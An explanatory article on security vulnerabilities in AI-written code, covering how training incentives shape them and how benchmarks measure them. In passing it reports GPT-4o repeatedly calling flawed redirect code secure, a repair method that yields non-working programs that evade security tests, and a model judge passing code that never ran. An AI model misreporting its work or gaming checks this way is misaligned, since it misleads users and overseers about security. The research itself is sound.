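# Security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code and the effect of training and evaluation incentives

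## Vulnerabilities, code models and how the models are trained

Large language models can write computer programs from a description in plain English, and professional programmers now leave much of their work to them. The resulting code often does what the user asked but contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Researchers have measured how often this happens in models, in the tools that companies build around them and in published software. They have also begun to ask how much the way companies train and grade the models contributes to the problem.

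### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. The US government's National Vulnerability Database uses a slightly narrower definition, given in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), under which exploiting the flaw must damage confidentiality (someone reads data they should not see), integrity (someone alters data they should not change) or availability (someone stops the system from working).

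Two public lists keep track of such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, is a numbered catalogue of types of mistake. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's input into a database command and so lets the user rewrite the command. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records specific flaws in specific products, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one.

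MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A careless line in a script that only its author runs is a weakness, but it probably endangers nobody. The distinction matters when reading the research because some studies count weaknesses and others count successful attacks.

### A forged log entry

Log injection, CWE-117, is about as simple as a weakness gets. Most server programs keep a log, a text file with one line per event, which administrators read when something has gone wrong. Suppose a program has to record each message it receives, together with the time. In the programming language Python, a function for this might be:

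```python
def log_line(timestamp, msg):
    return f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

The second line inserts the time and the message into a template. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found this same construction across model families when they read through insecure programs by hand. The message goes into the log exactly as the sender wrote it, and the sender may have put a line break in it. If somebody sends "hello", then a line break, then text that imitates a log entry, the file will contain:

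```
[09:00] Received: hello
[09:01] Received: payment approved
```

An administrator reading the file has no way to know that nobody sent a second message at 09:01. According to MITRE's *CWE-117* entry, an attacker can use forged lines to cover their tracks or implicate someone else. If another program reads the log automatically, the attacker may be able to make the file unusable or insert commands that exploit a flaw in that program.

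The repair takes one step, which is to remove line breaks before writing the message:

```python
def log_line(timestamp, msg):
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
    return f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

The attacker's text now ends up on the same line as "hello", where it looks odd and forges nothing. (MITRE recommends something stricter in general, namely accepting only input that matches a list of known good forms, since lists of bad characters tend to miss one. For this example the short repair is enough.)

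A programmer would normally check the function with a functional test, which runs the program on ordinary input and compares the result with what the programmer wanted. For the time 09:00 and the message "hello", the result should be "[09:00] Received: hello". Both versions return exactly that, and they give the same result for any other message without a line break. A security test runs the program on hostile input, here a message with a line break in it, and checks that the log gains only one line. The first version fails and the second passes. A functional test could even fail the repaired version, if the test's author had included an innocent two-line message and expected it back unchanged.

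For each of the 119 programming tasks in the *CWEval* benchmark, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution that passes every functional test. They kept words like "safe" and "unsafe" out of the task descriptions to imitate a user who is not thinking about security. They worry that people notice and discard broken code but miss flaws in working code, especially if they are not security experts.

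The flaw is older than AI-written code. The vulnerability database entry for CVE-2020-4072, listed under GCVE's *CWE-117*, concerns generator-jhipster-kotlin, a tool that produces web applications from templates without a language model. Applications generated with the affected login settings logged every invalid password reset attempt, including the email address the visitor supplied. Anyone could attempt a reset, so anyone could forge log entries. A mistake in a code generator can be repeated in every application it produces, and language models generate code for many more users than this tool did.

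### What each stage of training rewards

Companies usually train code models in several stages, in the order below, though they rarely publish their full methods. The later stages can overlap or repeat. Each stage adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve a score. The effect on security depends on how that score rates the two versions of the log function.

A model is first trained to predict the next token, a small piece of text, across an enormous body of existing text that includes public source code. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token by minimising the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all the tokens *x*ₜ in the text. The sum has no term for security. If most public programs write messages to their logs unchanged, a model predicts well by doing the same. The text also includes security advisories, textbooks and patches that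 explain log injection and how to stop it. A model can therefore learn that line breaks are dangerous but still not routinely remove them in the code it writes.

A model trained only to predict text learns to continue it, which is not quite the same as doing what a user asks. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The training computation is mostly the same, but developers now choose the examples, and their choice affects how secure the model's code is. If the answers always removed line breaks from logged input, the model would learn to do the same. If developers checked only that the programs run, the data would include versions with and without this fix, in whatever proportion they occurred. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore suggest that companies add log injection to their fine-tuning data.

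In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same request and marks one as better. Developers then either train a separate model to predict these judgments and use its predictions as a score, or train the code model directly on the pairs. Both methods reward the kinds of answers that judges prefer. This includes secure code if the judges look for security flaws, but a judge who tries both log functions on a few ordinary messages will see no difference in behaviour. The only visible difference is an extra line of code, which some judges may consider careful and others unnecessary.

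The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, an obvious source of scores is a set of functional tests. A machine runs the tests on the model's program and gives it, for example, 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it does not. This costs little and needs no human judge. Both log functions earn 1, so the score does not push the model from the insecure version toward the secure one, and whichever version the model wrote more often beforehand will receive most of the reinforcement. A developer can change this within reinforcement learning by writing a security test and adding it to the set, so that the insecure version earns 0.

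### Functions, whole programs and agents

"Code written by AI" covers tasks of very different sizes. In the smallest, the model completes a single function. In CWEval, for example, the model gets the function's name and inputs, the libraries it may use and a comment describing the intended behaviour, and it fills in the rest. Researchers like such tasks because any flaw must come from the model rather than the software around it, which is why Santos de Moura and colleagues chose them.

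A model has to make more decisions when it writes a whole program than when it writes a single function. A request for a small web shop may not mention a log, so the model decides whether to keep one and what goes in it. It also decides who may see which orders and where to store the passwords. Each of these decisions can go wrong in ways that would not be visible in any single function.

A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps, usually inside an existing project. Working this way can help or harm security. The agent may find and use the project's logging function that removes line breaks, or it may imitate careless code in a nearby file. It can also run the project's tests and correct its mistakes, but if those tests check only functionality, they will not reveal that its code lets an attacker forge log entries.

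How closely people check the result varies just as much. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for one extreme, in which the user describes what they want, accepts the code without really reading it, and asks for changes until the program seems to work. Karpathy had throwaway weekend projects in mind, but professional engineers soon adopted the practice for commercial software. An engineer who reads and questions every change an agent proposes is not vibe coding in this sense, though people sometimes use the term for all programming with AI. Vibe coders often check the program only by trying it out, which amounts to an informal functional test.

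### How much code AI writes

The software company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they reported that agents had written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. They put code written with some AI assistance at about 38% and code written entirely by hand at about 27%. (These add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) The shares varied widely among developers. Around 22% left more than four fifths of their code to agents, while those who work mainly in C and C++, where memory errors are a constant risk, still wrote 38% by hand.

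These are people's estimates of their own work, and JetBrains sells programming tools, although it weighted the sample to resemble developers worldwide. Activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, is consistent with the estimates. EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) that more than 40% of pull requests there (proposed changes to a project) began with an agent's first draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. People may have rewritten much of those drafts.

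Individual companies report higher figures. In April 2026, Google said that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by its engineers. In EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Elias Mercer warns against averaging company figures with surveys, because they measure different things among different people, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The evidence supports only professional developers' own estimate that the share is close to half.

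### Ability or incentives

Models may write insecure code because they do not know about a flaw or cannot work out where it applies. Or they may be able to write the secure version but not do so because little in their training or grading has favoured it. These explanations call for different remedies. If the first is right, the problem should shrink as models improve, but if the second is right, a model could become much better at programming and still leave out protections such as the line that removes line breaks.

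Log injection looks like a case of the second kind. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families and found that almost all working programs on the log injection tasks were insecure, regardless of the model's age or size. They write that this is "not a limit of capability". The fix is a single step, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed the same step in more than half of its working programs for a related weakness, HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), where a line break lets an attacker tamper with a web server's reply. The argument is good, but it depends on the related weakness, since no model did comparably well on log injection itself. The prompts also never mentioned security, so the experiment shows how the models behave by default but not whether they would write secure code if asked.

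A model asked for a log function will normally try to write one that runs without crashing, even if the user did not request that. Training strongly influences which unstated requirements a model tries to meet, so vulnerabilities should not simply be blamed on users who did not ask for secure code.

If ability is the obstacle, asking for secure code should help little, and security should rise roughly in step with general skill. If incentives are the obstacle, models should often fix a flaw when asked and leave it in otherwise, and their default behavior should change when developers change the training data or the score. Each explanation could be true of different flaws. Removing a line break is easy for anyone who thinks of it, whereas working out who may read which record across a large application is hard even for an expert looking for the problem. The clearest evidence would come from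 experiments that start from one model and change only what its training rewards.

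## How the security of generated code is measured

To find out whether a change in training makes code safer, researchers have to classify programs as secure or insecure, often thousands at a time. They can scan the source code with a tool, read it themselves, have a model read it, prove mathematically that it has certain properties, or run it and attack it. These methods often give different results for the same program, and the differences are large enough that the vulnerability rate can look reassuring under one method and alarming under another.

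### Static analysis

Static analysis searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tools. Bandit, which handles only Python, parses a program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs checks on the tree. Semgrep compares the code with rules that follow the syntax of the programming language. GitHub's CodeQL turns the program into a database that records how data moves through it, and researchers query the database for each weakness. To find log injection, for example, a query can look for data that travels from a source an outsider controls, such as a web request, to a log file without having its line breaks removed.

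The tools are cheap and fast, so they are popular in research, but they both raise false alarms and miss real flaws. According to *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL raises false alarms because it makes conservative approximations of what a program might do, and it misses flaws that depend on particular values or on events at run time. It could also miss the insecure log function from the previous section, because a query that traces data from a web request needs to find that source, and nothing in the function shows where the message comes from.

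False alarms also occur when a rule doesn't account for the program's purpose. BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete web applications, requires each application to accept connections from any network address, because otherwise the tests could not reach it. Semgrep has a rule that flags this setting.

A detector's recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. An early comparison suggested that recall could be very low. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each designed to invite a particular weakness. They reviewed the results by hand and found the targeted weakness in 96 programs (73.84%), while CodeQL flagged it in 24 (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%). CodeQL therefore caught at most a quarter of the cases, although 36 of the prompts came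 from examples in its own documentation. The manual score for a second model, InCoder, differed from Copilot's by only six points, so the measured rate depended far more on the detection method than on the model.

A detector can also get the overall share of secure programs about right while misjudging many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers label 1,080 programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own work. The reviewers considered 61% of them secure. Semgrep passed 60%, but its recall was 0.54 and its precision 0.52. These rates imply roughly 200 missed vulnerable programs and roughly 200 false alarms, which cancel each other out in the total. CodeQL passed 80% of the programs, with a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67.

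One of the missed programs checked addresses against a pattern, which was supposed to ensure that it redirected visitors only to pages on example.com. An address containing `example.com@evil.com` could pass this check, but a browser would treat the part before the @ as a user name and go to evil.com. Neither tool raised an alert, and GPT-4o repeatedly presented the code as secure.

Recall depends heavily on the tasks as well as on the tool. Lunghi and colleagues compared the alerts of Semgrep and Bandit with separate security checks on three sets of Python tasks. On SecEvalPlus, where many weaknesses have no distinctive pattern, the tools flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash that an attack could exploit. Recall was between 80% and 94% on RiskyPy, but RiskyPy includes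 only tasks where one of these two tools had flagged a model's solution. The tools also flagged most of the secure programs in RiskyPy, so an alert did little to distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones. On DeepSeek's BaxBench applications, an alert did not indicate a higher risk, since attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all working ones.

The problem gets worse when developers grade code with the same tool they used to improve it. Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of feeding a tool's alerts back to models working on RiskyPy tasks. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two of them.

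### Human reviewers and model judges

Researchers usually check their tools against human judgment, which is also uncertain. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, to label 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or not. The two agreed on 33 programs. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36. The experts differed mainly in strictness, with one labeling 30 programs secure and the other 17.

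Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.94 on the programs they both read. Their judgement was easier because each program came from a task with one target weakness, and they only had to decide whether it was present. A program they labelled secure may therefore contain some other flaw. Manual review is also slow. Two people can label a thousand short programs, but they could not practically label the 380,800 that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested.

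A language model can read that many programs and judge any of them without developers having to write rules or tests. Its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on code that three OpenAI models had written for CWEval, whose tests supplied the correct verdicts. Some detectors read the source code, while others read an execution trace, which records what the program did when it ran on a hostile input, including its output, errors and any security-relevant side effects.

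| Detector | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 on execution traces | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| Fixed rules on execution traces | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

Neither method of reading source code did well, given that random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.2 caught more than twice as many insecure cases as CodeQL, largely because it flagged code readily, including half of the secure cases. The trace-based detector had an advantage because the traces came from CWEval's own hostile inputs. It only had to recognise the damage from an attack that someone had already found, while a judge reading source code must also think of the attack. OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.2, so 61% may not be the best that judges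 of this kind can do.

Model judges can also be too lenient. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typos. GPT-5.1, which Lunghi and colleagues used as the judge for RiskyPy, did better. It agreed with the two experts on 74% and 72% of programs, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Where the experts agreed, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer 85% of the time. These results reasonably support using it to compare large groups of programs, but they are weaker evidence that any single verdict is correct.

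### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that no input can make a program break a stated rule. If one can, the verification software can often produce it, which is much stronger evidence than an alert. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that Tihanyi and colleagues applied the method to 331,000 C programs generated by nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable, with only minor differences between the models.

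C suits this approach because some rules, such as never reading past the end of an array, apply to every program in the language. But most security rules have to be written for each program. Somebody would need to specify that each message to the log function adds exactly one line, or which customers of a web shop may see which orders. A proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, and proving them generally becomes harder as programs grow.

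### Attacking the running program

Researchers can judge a program by what it does under attack rather than by its source code, using security tests like the log message with a line break in it. Peng and colleagues built CWEval around such tests. It covers 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has its own functional tests and a security test aimed at one weakness. The benchmark records the two results separately, which distinguishes working but insecure programs from secure ones that don't work. Peng and colleagues also wrote secure and insecure solutions to check the tests. The insecure solutions have to fail the security test, which confirms that it detects something the functional tests do not.

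The tests check only behaviour, so any implementation that behaves correctly will pass. For example, a log function can delete line breaks, replace them with spaces or write them out as visible symbols, and the log will gain one line in each case. A static rule would have to recognise every such repair. A failed security test also shows that the flaw has consequences when the program runs, which a static analysis alert cannot show.

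The method covers only the attacks somebody thought to include. For example, a function that removes the newline character but leaves the carriage return would pass if the hostile message contained only a newline. A program that passes CWEval has therefore withstood one kind of attack but may still have other flaws, and "secure" has only this limited meaning in studies that use the benchmark.

### Why security and function need a joint score

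If an evaluation measures only security, a program that does nothing will score well. For example, a log function that never writes to the log is immune to log injection. This problem is common in practice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes a case in which CodeGuard+, a method for making models write safer code, led a DeepSeek model to produce a useless program that would pass every security test.

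Lunghi and colleagues found the same effect on BaxBench. One repair method changed the network setting that Semgrep flags, so the tests could no longer reach the applications. The share of DeepSeek's programs that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to zero, but only 2.4% of the programs still worked, so counting successful attacks alone would have made the method look far better than it was.

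Scoring security and functionality on different tasks does not solve the problem, since a method can look safe on one set of tasks and capable on the other without ever producing a program that is both. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-examined three methods for making models write secure code. They report that between 37% and 60% of the outputs rated secure did not work, and that static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. The second figure is easier to question than the first because it depends partly on a demanding standard. A program counted as secure and working only if two static analysers, a model judge and a set of executable tests all approved it, so one mistaken rejection was enough to fail a good program.

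### The formulas

Models do not always give the same answer to the same request, so researchers usually draw several programs per task. Suppose they draw *n* programs for a task, of which *p* work and *b* both work and pass the security test. Write C(*a*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *a*. If somebody picks *k* of the *n* programs at random, the chance that none of them works is C(*n* − *p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The two main scores follow from this:

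func@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *p*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

func-sec@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

So func@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs works, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one both works and passes the security test. Cannavale and colleagues, whose definitions Santos de Moura and colleagues adopt, added two measures that compare these results:

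functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

conditional vulnerability rate = (*p* − *b*) / *p*

For a group of tasks, *p* and *b* in the last formula are totals over the whole group.

Suppose a model generates 10 programs for one task, and 8 of them work, but only 3 of those 8 are also secure. Then func@1 is 8/10 and func-sec@1 is 3/10, a gap of 0.5. Since 5 of the 8 working programs are insecure, the conditional vulnerability rate is 62.5%.

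When *k* is 5, func@5 is 1, because only two programs fail to work and any five must include a working one. Of the 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, 21 use only the seven programs that are not both working and secure, so func-sec@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| func@k | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| func-sec@k | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The same ten programs now seem to have almost no security problem. The conditional rate is still 62.5%, because it does not depend on *k*.

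The gap can also stay the same while the conditional rate improves. An older model that produced 5 working programs out of 10, none of them secure, would have a gap of 5/10 at *k* = 1, the same as the newer model in the example, but a conditional rate of 100%. Judging by the gap alone, a reader would see no improvement, even though the newer model writes three secure programs and the older one wrote none. A model that never produces a working program has a gap of zero, so the gap makes sense only next to the two scores it comes from. The conditional rate ignores programs that do not work, so a model that wrote one secure, working program and nine broken ones would score a perfect 0%.

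### One attempt or many

The right value of *k* depends on the question. *k* = 1 describes a person who asks for a function and accepts the first answer. The score for *k* = 5 applies to someone who gets five programs and can tell which one is secure. Most users can't do this because they have no security test. If they try the programs and choose randomly among those that work, their risk in the example is still 62.5%.

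Larger values of k are more useful for finding out what a model can do. Suppose two models both score 0.3 on func-sec@1. One writes secure code in 3 of 10 attempts on every task, while the other always writes secure code on 30% of the tasks and never does on the rest. On func-sec@5, the first scores 0.92 and the second still scores 0.3. The first model evidently has the ability but uses it unreliably, so changing what its training rewards might help a lot. The second may lack the ability on most tasks, or it may leave out the protection unless the prompt mentions it. Log injection shows that the latter can happen, if Santos de Moura and colleagues are right that models don't lack the ability to prevent it.

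Santos de Moura and colleagues draw 100 programs per task and report results for both *k* = 1 and *k* = 50. Some of their conclusions depend on which *k* is used. At *k* = 50, the gap is significantly narrower for Google's newest flagship in the study than for its oldest, but at *k* = 1 the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

### When the tests are wrong

All these formulas depend on the test results being correct. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave Anthropic's Claude models written security requirements, scored the resulting code on two benchmarks, BaxBench and DualGauge, and then reviewed each failure. BaxBench runs real attacks against web applications, while DualGauge runs short Python programs and uses a model, GPT-4o, to judge the results.

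The tests cover little. Each BaxBench scenario has between one and four security tests, and the whole benchmark checks 13 types of weakness. Of the 28 applications that a model wrote with the requirements in hand, 16 contained some limit on how many requests or resources a user could consume. None of those written from the ordinary prompt did. No test looks for such a limit, so it earned no credit. (Farinha searched for the presence of these protections and did not check that they worked.)

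Code sometimes failed the functional tests because it was stricter than the tests allowed for. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test tried to register with "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. A third rejected a login request because it contained a field that the task's specification did not list. This also prevented one of the security tests from logging in, so the application got no security result.

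On DualGauge, 23 tasks went from failing to passing all security tests once the model had the requirements, but the code for 17 of them failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to a protection the test did not expect, four to details the task never stated, four to the software that ran the tests, and two to mistakes in the generated code.

Other programs passed when they should not have. In two DualGauge tasks, the code did not run at all under the tests, but the judge read it and marked every security test as passed. Another task asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and guards against endless loops, and the security test requested the number at position 10¹⁵. One program rejected the request immediately and the other kept computing until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds, but the judge passed both. The judge also failed some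 good code, including two cryptographic programs identical to ones it had passed.

The joint score for security and function also depended on a fault in the test software. DualGauge inserted a line in the wrong place, so 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements could not start. Before Farinha fixed this with a three-line repair, programs written with the requirements passed all functional and security tests on 11 tasks, compared with 12 for programs written without them. After the repair, the first figure rose to 18, though the difference from 12 could still be due to chance. The number of tasks on which programs written with the requirements passed all security tests hardly changed, from 44 to 46, compared with 26 for programs written without them.

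Farinha wrote the manual that the requirements came from and decided alone what caused each failure, after seeing the results. An author in that position has a reason to blame the tests, so the proportions deserve some caution. The individual cases are easier to trust because anyone can check whether a task mentions five-character passwords.

If the prompt does not mention security, even a perfect test cannot show whether a model left out a protection because it could not write one or because it did not infer that one was wanted, as Farinha also points out.

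### Test tasks in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it has seen, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar code.

Security benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because they are often built from published examples of weaknesses. Siddiq and Santos adapted 85 of their 130 tasks from such examples: 36 from CodeQL's documentation, 34 from the documentation of another analyser, 11 from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses and 4 from an earlier study of Copilot. CodeQL's documentation shows good code next to bad, so the solutions may have been in the training data of models trained on the public web before the benchmark existed. Siddiq and Santos also published an insecure answer to each prompt, so contamination could raise or lower a security score, depending on whether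 the model memorised the secure or the insecure version.

Comparisons between old and new models are the most vulnerable to distortion from test tasks appearing in training data. Peng and colleagues released CWEval in 2025. The oldest models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested date from 2024 and cannot have been trained on it, but the newest came out in 2026 and might have been. Some of the improvement between them could come from this exposure. It cannot have helped much with log injection, where the newest models remain almost as insecure as the oldest. For the weaknesses that newer models avoid more often, the cleanest check would be whether a model scores as well on equivalent tasks written after its training ended.

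## Tests of single functions across model generations

In the first widely cited measurement, from 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, write 1,689 programs and found about 40% of them vulnerable. They had chosen situations that invite a particular weakness, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary code is vulnerable. Early tests of ChatGPT gave no better results. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one in which only 5 of 21 programs were secure without further prompting.

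These results describe models that few programmers would choose now. To learn whether newer models write safer code, researchers have to give successive versions the same tasks and judge the answers the same way.

### Seven families, three versions each

The largest comparison of this kind appeared in October 2026. Santos de Moura and colleagues had three successive versions from each of seven model families complete each of the 119 CWEval functions 100 times. Two of the families, from Google and OpenAI, are private. The other five (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) are open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The newest versions came out between February and August 2026, so the study does not cover GPT-6.

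In all seven families, the newest flagship writes code that both works and is secure more often than the oldest one did. But none of the newest flagships closes the functionality-security gap, which is the share of programs that work but fail the security test. At *k* = 1, the gap ranges from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table gives the change in each family's gap at *k* = 1 since its first version. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change (*p* < 0.05).

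| Family | First to middle version | First to newest version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.205* | −0.175* |
| DeepSeek | −0.011 | −0.094* |
| MiniMax | +0.010 | −0.056* |
| Qwen | +0.005 | −0.050* |
| Z.ai | −0.014 | −0.046* |
| Moonshot | +0.005 | −0.037* |
| Google | −0.065* | −0.027 |

The table alone contains 14 comparisons, so some of the smaller changes might not be significant under a stricter threshold, though OpenAI's would be. OpenAI made all of its progress between GPT-4o in 2024, which had a gap of about 0.30, and GPT-5 in 2025, which had a gap of about 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol has not improved on that.

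The share of Google's programs that both work and are secure rose more than any other family's. Google still appears to have made the least progress, mostly because the measure is the gap between that share and the share that work. The share that work rose by about as much, from 69% to 94%, so the gap hardly changed. These figures imply that about 44% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working programs were insecure, against about 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Someone who makes 100 requests still gets nearly as many insecure working programs as in 2024, but also gets many more secure ones.

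In three of the open-weight families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap with 50 attempts per task widened significantly at the middle version, but there was no similar change at *k* = 1. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the middle models had stopped producing any secure solution to some tasks, while their first attempts remained at least as secure as before. All three families recovered in the next version, so comparing only the oldest and newest models would not have shown the setback.

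The cause of the overall improvement is hard to identify because the versions differ in size, in specialisation and in whether the model reasons (writes out intermediate working) before it answers. The first OpenAI and Google models did not reason, and the later ones do. But reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement, since none of the DeepSeek models in the study reasoned and DeepSeek's gap still narrowed more than any other except OpenAI's. Size cannot explain all of it either, because DeepSeek's gap at *k* = 50 narrowed between its first two versions, which are the same size. The most likely remaining cause is changes in training, which could include exposure to the benchmark itself.

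### Smaller and cheaper models

Many companies offer a compact model alongside their flagship, for users who want to save money or run the model on their own machine. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 such pairs at both values of *k*. They found no significant difference in 13 of the 22 comparisons. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at *k* = 1 is about 0.05 narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two models write secure, working code equally often, so the gap is narrower only because Flash writes fewer working programs overall. In effect, it produces broken code in some cases where Pro produces insecure code. Flash also came out six months after Pro, so size is not the only difference between them.

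DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code almost as often as the larger V4 Pro but secure code less often, and a user who tries out the programs would hardly notice the difference. OpenAI's compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest vulnerability rates.

### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) stay near the maximum rate in almost every model and in every programming language. When setting a web header, the models often check the header's type carefully but insert its value with any line breaks intact. GPT-5 partly succeeded on this weakness, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of that gain. Different companies trained these models independently, so Santos de Moura and colleagues suspect a cause that the whole field shares. Public code, which all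 the companies train on, is an obvious candidate.

Many other weaknesses have become rarer. Every family improved on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), where an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Results vary more for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a web page includes a visitor's text without neutralising it, so the text can run as a program in other people's browsers. OpenAI's flagship now avoids this weakness in all its working programs, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax have cut their rates substantially. But Qwen's rate has stayed at the maximum, and Moonshot's has risen.

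Some flaws have come back or appeared for the first time in newer models. One CWEval task asks for a function that searches a text for a pattern, where the caller supplies both. Older models write code that searches for the pattern as literal text. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that treats it as a regular expression, a notation that can describe many strings. This makes the function more flexible, but some regular expressions take extremely long to run on certain texts, so an attacker who supplies both can tie up the server (CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption). Both versions would pass a test on ordinary input. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether training favours such general solutions.

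The newest OpenAI models also write code that reads past the end of a block of memory (CWE-125) on a task where GPT-4o never made that mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190) among the newest models in the study, although its predecessor almost never made this error. Integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks, so a large change in a rate may reflect a single task. The regressions still matter to anyone who upgrades, because a model that is more secure on average can introduce a new flaw in the kind of code they write.

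### How libraries and prompts steer the result

The same weakness can be common in one programming language and almost absent in another. To find out why, Santos de Moura and colleagues read insecure and secure programs side by side. They concluded that models tend to take the shortest path the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure.

Their clearest example involves YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings. In Python, the popular library PyYAML offers several ways to read it, including these two:

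```python
data = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)   # can run code hidden in the text
data = yaml.safe_load(text)                  # reads plain data only
```

The CWEval prompt for this task imports the unsafe YAML loader. About four in five working Python programs used it, and all of those were insecure. The rest called `safe_load` and were all secure. None of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw, but they used a YAML library that is safe by default, so the models could avoid the flaw without knowing anything about security.

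Signature checking shows the same effect with the languages reversed. A web service can give a user a signed token as proof of identity. The service creates the signature from the token and a secret key, using one of a family of algorithms called HMAC, and later checks it with the same key. A careful program accepts only the algorithm it expects. In Go and C, 73% and 71% of working programs were insecure, and the insecure programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected accepted any HMAC algorithm. In Python the rate was 4%. The Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names the allowed algorithm, so almost every program named one. (An attacker would still need the secret key to forge a signature under another HMAC algorithm, so the flaw is milder than a missing check.)

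C has the highest overall vulnerability rate in 27 of the 32 models because it does badly on weaknesses that other languages share. The tasks on memory errors, for which C is notorious, have the lowest rate in every model. To prevent cross-site scripting, for instance, a Python or Go program can neutralise the visitor's text with one call to an existing function, whereas in C the model has to write that function itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash brought its cross-site scripting rate close to zero in Python and Go, but all of its working C programs were insecure.

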